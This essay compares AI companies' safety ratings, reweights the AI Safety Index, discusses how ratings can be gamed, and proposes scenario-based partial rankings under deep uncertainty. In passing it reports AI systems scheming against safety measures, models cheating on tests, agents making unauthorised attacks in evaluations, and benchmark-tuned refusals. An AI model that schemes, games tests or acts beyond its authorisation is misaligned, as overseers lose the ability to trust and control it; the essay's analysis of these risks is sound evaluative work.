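Readers can treat Meta and Google DeepMind as roughly level in their written commitments. There is much stronger evidence that Google DeepMind does more in practice, since it ranked above Meta overall in AI Lab Watch and in three successive editions of the AI Safety Index.

### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

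Stein-Perlman calls AI Lab Watch's scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses the words more than the numbers. A reader of his *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. The AI Safety Index avoids some of these judgements by weighting its six domains equally, but equal weighting is also a choice, and a person concerned about catastrophic risk might reasonably give more weight to Existential Safety than to Current Harms.

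The Future of Life Institute's domain grades for July 2026 can be reweighted. The last three columns below use its letter grades, converted back into numbers on the institute's own scale.

| Company | Published score | Letters, equal weights | Letters, without Current Harms | Letters, Current Harms at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.61 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.06 |
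| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The top three keep their order in every column. Google DeepMind also has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains, so no set of weights could put Meta ahead. They are closest on Safety Frameworks, where Google DeepMind has a C and Meta has a C-.

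Meta and Z.ai can change places, because Z.ai has a C- for Current Harms and Meta has a D-. On the other five domains, Meta averages 1.12 and Z.ai 0.34. If Current Harms gets a share w of the weight and the other domains split the rest equally, their scores are:

Meta = 0.7w + 1.12(1 − w)

Z.ai = 1.7w + 0.34(1 − w)

Z.ai overtakes Meta if Current Harms gets more than about 44% of the weight, and Alibaba Cloud overtakes Meta at about 39%. Weights like these would be hard to justify in a comparison of catastrophic risk, though a business choosing a chatbot for the public might want them.

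A comparison of catastrophic risk could instead leave out Current Harms entirely, which would raise xAI from seventh place to fifth on letter values, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. xAI got an F in that domain partly because of the sexual images people made with Grok, which are a serious harm but not a catastrophic one. However, the domain also covers protection against fine-tuning and the handling of major incidents, which matter for catastrophic risk, so dropping all of it is a crude adjustment.

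Rounding makes xAI's rise even less certain. Z.ai's score is 0.57 when calculated from its letter grades, but the institute reports 0.88. The letter grades also put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, reversing the published order. If the institute rounds domain grades down, as it appears to do with overall grades, an F can stand for any average from 0 to just under 0.7. A company with several Fs can therefore lose much of its score when the letters are converted back to numbers.

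We can use the published overall scores to check how much this matters. xAI's overall score of 0.65 is the average of six domain scores, so those scores add up to about 3.9. Its F for Current Harms contributes between 0 and 0.7, so its other five domains average between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud and 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai. These ranges overlap, so the grades don't show which of the three would come first without Current Harms.

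Rounding is less likely to change comparisons where the gap between scores is larger. Even allowing for rounding, Z.ai would overtake Meta at some weight, though that weight could be anywhere from about 38% to 49%. Google DeepMind stays ahead of Meta under any weighting of the domains, because an average that earns a C is always higher than one that earns a C-.

Giving more weight to Existential Safety doesn't help to separate the lower six companies, because they all have an F there.

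### What an average can hide

An average lets strength in one area offset weakness in another, which can be misleading when the weakness would defeat the other protections.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models that would each carry a 1% yearly risk without safeguards. A stolen model has no filters, so a rater scores each company on both the share of the risk its filters remove while the model stays on its servers and the chance that nobody steals the model that year.

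| | Filters | Security against theft | Average score | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 0% | 45% | 1.00% |
| Company B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.84% |

Company A has the higher average but also the higher risk, because thieves are certain to steal its model, and its filters remove no risk once they do. Company B's filters work only if its model isn't stolen, so its two measures together remove 16% of the risk (40% × 40%).

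Real scores can combine in a similar way. Anthropic came first in AI Lab Watch in July 2025 with 27%, and about 21 of those 27 points came from risk assessment and support for safety research. It earned only about 2.4 of the 45 points available for preventing misuse, protecting models from the most capable thieves, and preventing scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures. Its lead therefore came mostly from studying the dangers rather than safeguarding against them. Stein-Perlman was also rating preparation for future systems, so these low scores don't mean Anthropic's models at the time were unprotected.

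Averaging across a company's models has the same problem. In the tests that iAfrica reports, one Google model was the hardest to hijack and another cheated more than half the time, so an average wouldn't accurately describe either model.

One alternative is to rate each company by its weakest domain. In the July 2026 index, each company's overall grade would then be its Existential Safety grade. Under this rule, a good record on transparency can't make up for the lack of a plan for controlling very capable AI. But the rule ignores most of the other evidence, so a company could improve in five domains without its grade changing. Publishing the domain grades beside the average, as the Future of Life Institute does, is more useful than publishing only the average or only the lowest grade.

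The institute's averages also combine the grades of several reviewers, which it keeps confidential. Suppose three reviewers grade two companies in one domain:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company C | B (3.0) | D (1.0) | D (1.0) | 1.67 |
| Company D | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | 1.30 |

Company C has the higher average, although two of the three reviewers preferred Company D. Readers who see only the published grades can't tell whether the index ranks any two companies against the preference of most reviewers in this way. They also can't check whether leaving out one reviewer would change the order, or look for the rater effect that Berg and colleagues found in ESG scores. A reviewer who gives Anthropic high grades in every domain may have found good evidence in each, or may have let a general impression affect all of them.

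Confidentiality may make reviewers more willing to criticise powerful companies. The institute could keep much of that benefit by publishing the grades without the reviewers' names, though with only seven reviewers, people might guess who gave some of the grades.

### Higher scores without lower risk

Companies can raise their scores through changes that do little or nothing to make their models safer. Berg and colleagues warn that chief executives whose pay depends on an ESG rating may meet the target without achieving its purpose.

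Information Sharing is probably the easiest category of the AI Safety Index in which a developer can raise its score without changing its safeguards. Its indicators include signing voluntary agreements, answering the institute's survey and publishing the instructions given to models. If xAI raised its grade there from a D to a B-, its overall score would rise by about 0.28 points to 0.93, moving it from seventh place to fifth.

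Signing a pledge can also raise a company's score elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies without a safety framework got some credit in that domain for signing relevant safety commitments. DeepSeek and Mistral still got an F, and one reviewer dismissed such signatures as "generic and used only as a reference".

A company could improve its SaferAI score by rewriting its framework, because firmer wording earns more points. SaferAI publishes suggestions for improving every score. If a company at the median of 18% went from 0% to 75% on 13 of the 65 criteria, and those criteria had average weight, its score would rise by 15 points to 33%, level with OpenAI's. It would keep that score even if it never carried out the new commitments, though carrying them out might make its models much safer. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to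 make strong promises mainly for their reputation.

Developers can't easily improve test results by rewriting a document, but they can train a model to do well on a particular test. The Current Harms domain uses several public benchmarks, whose questions developers can study. A model could learn to refuse requests worded like those in a benchmark and still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. Private test questions, such as Gray Swan's, make it harder to train a model for the test.

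A single standard rating would end the disagreements but make gaming easier. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. The same argument applies to AI, because a company that has to satisfy several raters with different methods can't do well with all of them by making one superficial change. This protection is weaker when raters borrow from each other. Since the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, a company could raise both ratings just by improving the wording of its framework.

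## What can be ranked when the probabilities are unknown?

Raters disagree even about safety frameworks, which anyone can read. Ranking companies by their chance of causing a catastrophe is much harder, because nobody knows those chances even roughly. Some comparisons are still valid without them, and researchers who study long-term policy have developed methods that help find these comparisons.

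### Deep uncertainty

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model that describes how the main forces affect one another;
- the probabilities of the things they are unsure about;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

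A bet on a roulette wheel is uncertain but not deeply uncertain, because everyone agrees how the wheel works, what the odds are and that winning is better than losing.

Comparisons of AI developers involve all three problems. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate their frequency from past cases. Researchers also disagree about how one would happen. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers about the main danger of the next ten years. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose economic and political effects, while fewer chose AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend.

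It is also unclear which company will be ahead when dangerous systems arrive, since the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed about every seven weeks. Companies keep much of their internal practice and some of their most capable models secret. And people value outcomes differently. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power may welcome an open-weight release that someone worried about biological weapons would want to stop.

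Under these conditions, Lempert and his co-authors warn, a policy built around a single best guess may fail when the future turns out differently. They recommend using computers to generate hundreds to millions of plausible futures and looking for a "robust" strategy, one that does reasonably well in a wide range of them, judged by the values of everyone involved. They developed the method for choosing policies and demonstrated it on global sustainable development, but a ranking can be tested the same way. If company A adds more risk than company B in every plausible future, A ranks as the larger contributor regardless of how likely each future is.

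### How far expert estimates differ

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024, it asked them for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and staff at frontier companies were probably underrepresented.

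Other estimates, shown in the table, concern different events and deadlines. They come from The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* and *Will AI kill us all* (2026).

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
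| Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and other experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
| Median expert on a 2026 panel | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 272 experts surveyed in late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause mass casualties or losses above $100 billion | 2030 | 21.5% | NDTV Profit |
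| Nine expert forecasters in 2023 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | AI causes human extinction | None given | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all* |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI | AI causes human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% | *Will AI kill us all* |

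Estimates differ partly because they define catastrophe differently, so a high estimate and a low one can be compatible. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave a 5% chance with rapid AI progress, and 1% with slow progress, of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by the same date.

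But people also disagree when they answer the same question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, looked at 1,321 researchers' answers to the extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%. The models' agreement is weak evidence, because their answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing.

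Discussion may not narrow the gap much either. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and people worried about AI worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow that gap by only about one point.

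All these figures are for the whole world. Someone who knew the true total would still have to decide how much of it to assign to each company.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some critics think people can learn very little about the world from such estimates. A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that people should examine the steps by which AI could lead to disaster and the assumptions behind any probability. Its two authors have long criticised predictions of environmental apocalypse and claim no special knowledge of AI.

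They apply this to a 2025 RAND study of extinction scenarios. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gas to wipe out humanity. The essayists find it unclear why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

They also see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, because the well-known incidents happened in tests designed to push models to their limits. This caution is fair for most of the incidents, but some of the models involved, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were also commercial products, which testers had run without their usual filters. If a safeguard failed or someone removed it, the same behaviour could appear outside a test.

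Forecasters usually extrapolate from past cases or calculate from a theory. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that neither method is reliable for extinction by AI, which has no close precedent and no adequate theory.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes a case where scientists did have a theory. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reactions released it, so the fire could not sustain itself. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for advanced AI. That supports the sceptics' complaint about the numbers, but it also means nobody can rule out the danger as Bethe did.

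There is no proven method for estimating these probabilities, so someone who dismisses 10% as a guess has no better basis for 0.1%. Hegemon's *We’re all going to die?* suggests treating the figures as levels of personal confidence, which people can still use as long as they don't mistake them for odds. Rough figures may also be enough for some decisions. A commenter on Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies.

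Forecasters can also test themselves on smaller harms. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. The smallest would cost a billion pounds or kill a thousand people, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens, although a good record on them would not prove that anyone can forecast extinction.

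For comparisons of companies, the sceptics' objection matters less, because a ranking has to establish only which of two risks is larger.

### An interval case with no order

Suppose only the first developer to build a dangerous system matters. Developer A is careful and is ahead of developer B, which is less careful.

| | Chance of building the system first | Chance of failing with it | Resulting risk |
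|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 40–60% | 2–10% | 0.8–6% |
| Developer B | 5–15% | 10–40% | 0.5–6% |

A's lowest risk is 40% × 2%, or 0.8%, and its highest is 60% × 10%, or 6%. B's figures come from the same calculation. The evidence is compatible with a risk of 5% for A and 1% for B, or the reverse, so it does not determine which risk is higher. Taking the middle of each range would give A 3% and B 2.5%. That would justify ranking A higher only if the middle values were more likely than the others, and the ranges do not show which values are more likely.

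A small version of the method that Lempert and his co-authors recommend shows which unknown matters most. Giving each of the four inputs its lowest, middle and highest value produces 81 combinations. A has the higher risk in 44 of them and B in 34, and they tie in three. These counts are not probabilities, since some combinations may be much more likely than others. But they change a lot with A's chance of failing:

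- At 2%, A has the higher risk in 4 of 27 combinations.
- At 6%, it has the higher risk in 17 of 27.
- At 10%, it has the higher risk in 23 of 27.

Raising A's chance of being first from 40% to 60% increases the count only from 13 to 16 of 27. An investigator who can look into only one of the four inputs should therefore find out how often A's precautions would fail.

### When overlapping ranges still give an order

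Now suppose A and B use the same safety method, and nobody knows how well it will work on much more capable systems. Its failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, but it is the same for both companies. A has a 40% chance of building such a system first, and B has a 20% chance.

| The method's failure rate | A's risk | B's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 12% | 6% |

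The two ranges overlap between 0.4% and 6%, but A's risk is always twice B's. Comparing A's lowest figure with B's highest would assume that the same method works for A and fails for B.

This works only for unknowns that affect both companies alike. If B could be anywhere from half to three times as likely to fail as A, A's risk could be anywhere from four times B's to two thirds of it, and the two could not be ranked.

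Disagreement about total risk is therefore less of an obstacle to ranking developers than it seems. Much of the disagreement is about how hard very capable AI is to control, a problem every developer faces. The quality of safeguards is a separate unknown for each company, so an audit comparing two companies' safeguards could do more to settle how they rank than another survey about extinction.

### Methods that don't need exact probabilities

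Dominance requires the fewest assumptions. One developer ranks above another, however the criteria are weighted, if it adds at least as much risk on every relevant criterion and more on at least one. Raschka's comparison of open-weight models contains a fairly clear case. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was much closer to the best closed models than Amazon's Ergo was. Users can strip the safeguards from either, so attackers get more general capability from Kimi and no less access.

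One company as a whole rarely dominates another. Anthropic did better than xAI in the main safety ratings, in FAR.AI's jailbreak test and in both cheating tests, but its models are more capable than xAI's and so could do more harm. Many other pairs have the same problem.

Analysts can learn more by ranking companies within scenarios. An analyst describes one possible future in enough detail to decide which facts matter, ranks the companies in it, then repeats the ranking for different futures. An order that stays the same in every scenario tested is robust in the sense that Lempert and his co-authors use for strategies.

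A reversal test measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a proposed order, as with the weights at which Z.ai would overtake Meta in the AI Safety Index. In the first example above, A is between 2.7 (40 ÷ 15) and 12 (60 ÷ 5) times as likely as B to be first. A has the higher risk if B is less than 2.7 times as likely as A to fail, and B has the higher risk if it is more than 12 times as likely. People who think B is worse would need to show at least that B is more than 2.7 times as likely to fail, and can look for evidence about that ratio.

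The results can go into a partial ranking, which lists only the pairs of companies whose order holds for all plausible probabilities. Tiers are easier to read but can imply an order that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose separate evidence for each of three companies puts their risks at 3–6%, 2–4% and 1–2.5%. The first company is riskier than the third, but the second company's range overlaps with both. Two tiers would have to place the second company either below the first or above the third, while a partial ranking would record only that the first is riskier than the third.

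### Three scenarios

The next table uses invented figures to apply the scenario method to a careful leader and a careless follower. It covers only direct risk, the harm from a company's own systems.

| Scenario | Danger of the leader's models without safeguards, relative to the follower's | Danger left by the leader's safeguards | Danger left by the follower's safeguards | Leader's remaining risk relative to the follower's |
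|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | 3 times | 90% | 95% | 2.8 times |
| Misuse | 3 times | 10% | 60% | Half |
| Slow progress | 1.5 times | 10% | 60% | A quarter |

In the hard-alignment scenario, present safety methods mostly fail on very capable systems, so careful and careless developers lose control almost equally often. The order then depends mainly on who builds such systems first. Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google DeepMind would rank above Mistral. Even if Mistral's system were certain to fail and Anthropic's failed only half the time, Anthropic would contribute more risk if it were more than twice as likely to be first. That seems a safe assumption for now, because every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

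In the misuse scenario, attackers use whichever available model helps them most. If open-weight models can already give enough help, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek contribute more to the risk than Anthropic and OpenAI, because attackers can run open-weight models without filters. If an attack requires abilities that only the best closed models have, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute more, since a few people may get past even strong filters. In hacking, open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by four to seven months. Unless that lag grows, open-weight models would match any given ability within a few months, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would then rank higher.

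The slow-progress scenario draws on one from the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. Slower progress shrinks the differences in capability between companies. At the recent pace of 14.5 index points a year, a company six months behind trails by about seven points. If progress slowed to four points a year, it would trail by only two. Differences in safeguards would then matter more, which would tend to rank careless companies above careful ones in contribution to risk.

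| Comparison of direct risk | Hard alignment | Misuse | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and xAI | Anthropic probably higher | xAI higher if Grok gives attackers enough help | xAI probably higher |
| Anthropic and Mistral | Anthropic higher | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo | Kimi higher | Kimi higher | Kimi slightly higher or level |

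Kimi and Ergo are the only pair that ranks in the same order in all three scenarios, and this ranking covers only the two models, not everything Moonshot and Amazon do. Including indirect effects, such as Amazon's support for Anthropic, could change how the two companies compare.

The evidence doesn't support ranking Anthropic above or below OpenAI in any scenario. Each has at times had the leading model, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either, and in AISI's tests both companies' agents made unauthorised attacks. Anthropic and xAI can probably be ranked in each scenario, but their order reverses between scenarios. People who rank those two differently may therefore agree on the evidence but expect different scenarios.

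Comparisons between two versions of the same company's plans are more reliable. Filters reduce a model's direct risk in the misuse scenario and probably don't increase it in the other two. The exception would be if a company released a model that it would have held back without the filters. Releasing a model's weights openly increases its risk of misuse.

### Does refusing to rank help the worst company?

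If regulators act only when the ranking is clear, a company with poor safeguards could benefit from keeping its evidence secret. Outsiders would then give it a wide range of risk estimates, and it could tell regulators that nobody has shown it to be more dangerous than its rivals.

Regulators can remove that advantage by making the company prove that its risk is acceptable. Suppose the limit for a release is a 1% risk and the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.5% to 6%. The estimate still has to include the whole range, but the regulator can refuse permission until the company shows that its risk is below 1%. This requirement also burdens small, careful companies that can't afford to produce the evidence, so it makes most sense for models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

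Forcing companies into a complete order doesn't reliably expose the worst one either. In the interval case, ranking by the middle values puts A first, which would protect B if B is actually more dangerous. People may also choose whichever ranking suits them. Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert* notes that under deep uncertainty, people embrace predictions that best justify their preferred solutions.

A regulator can often act without deciding which company is worse. Suppose company A's risk is 6% under hard alignment, 1% under misuse and 0.5% under slow progress, while company B's is 1%, 4% and 1%. The regulator can either audit one company, which halves that company's risk, or apply a common rule that cuts both companies' risks by 40%. The regret of a choice is how far it falls short of the best choice in the same scenario, a measure that Lempert and his co-authors also use. For simplicity, the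 table adds the reductions in the two companies' risks.

| Choice | Reduction under hard alignment | Under misuse | Under slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit A | 3 points | 0.5 points | 0.25 points | 1.5 points |
| Audit B | 0.5 points | 2 points | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Common rule | 2.8 points | 2 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |

The common rule is best or nearly best in every scenario, even though the order of A and B varies. But if the rule cut both risks by less than about 21%, auditing A would have a smaller maximum regret than adopting it.

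*Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2006) recommends strategies that work across many futures to help leaders avoid paralysis. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly proposes that policymakers be able to act early and that rules respond quickly as conditions change. A regulator could start with the common rule and concentrate on one company later if an audit or incident showed which scenario was closer to the truth.

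The objection is stronger for someone who has to choose between companies, such as an engineer with offers from Anthropic and xAI. The engineer has no common rule to use, and refusing to compare the two companies would mean choosing by salary or prestige. The engineer has to judge which scenario is most likely and how much difference one more employee would make in it.
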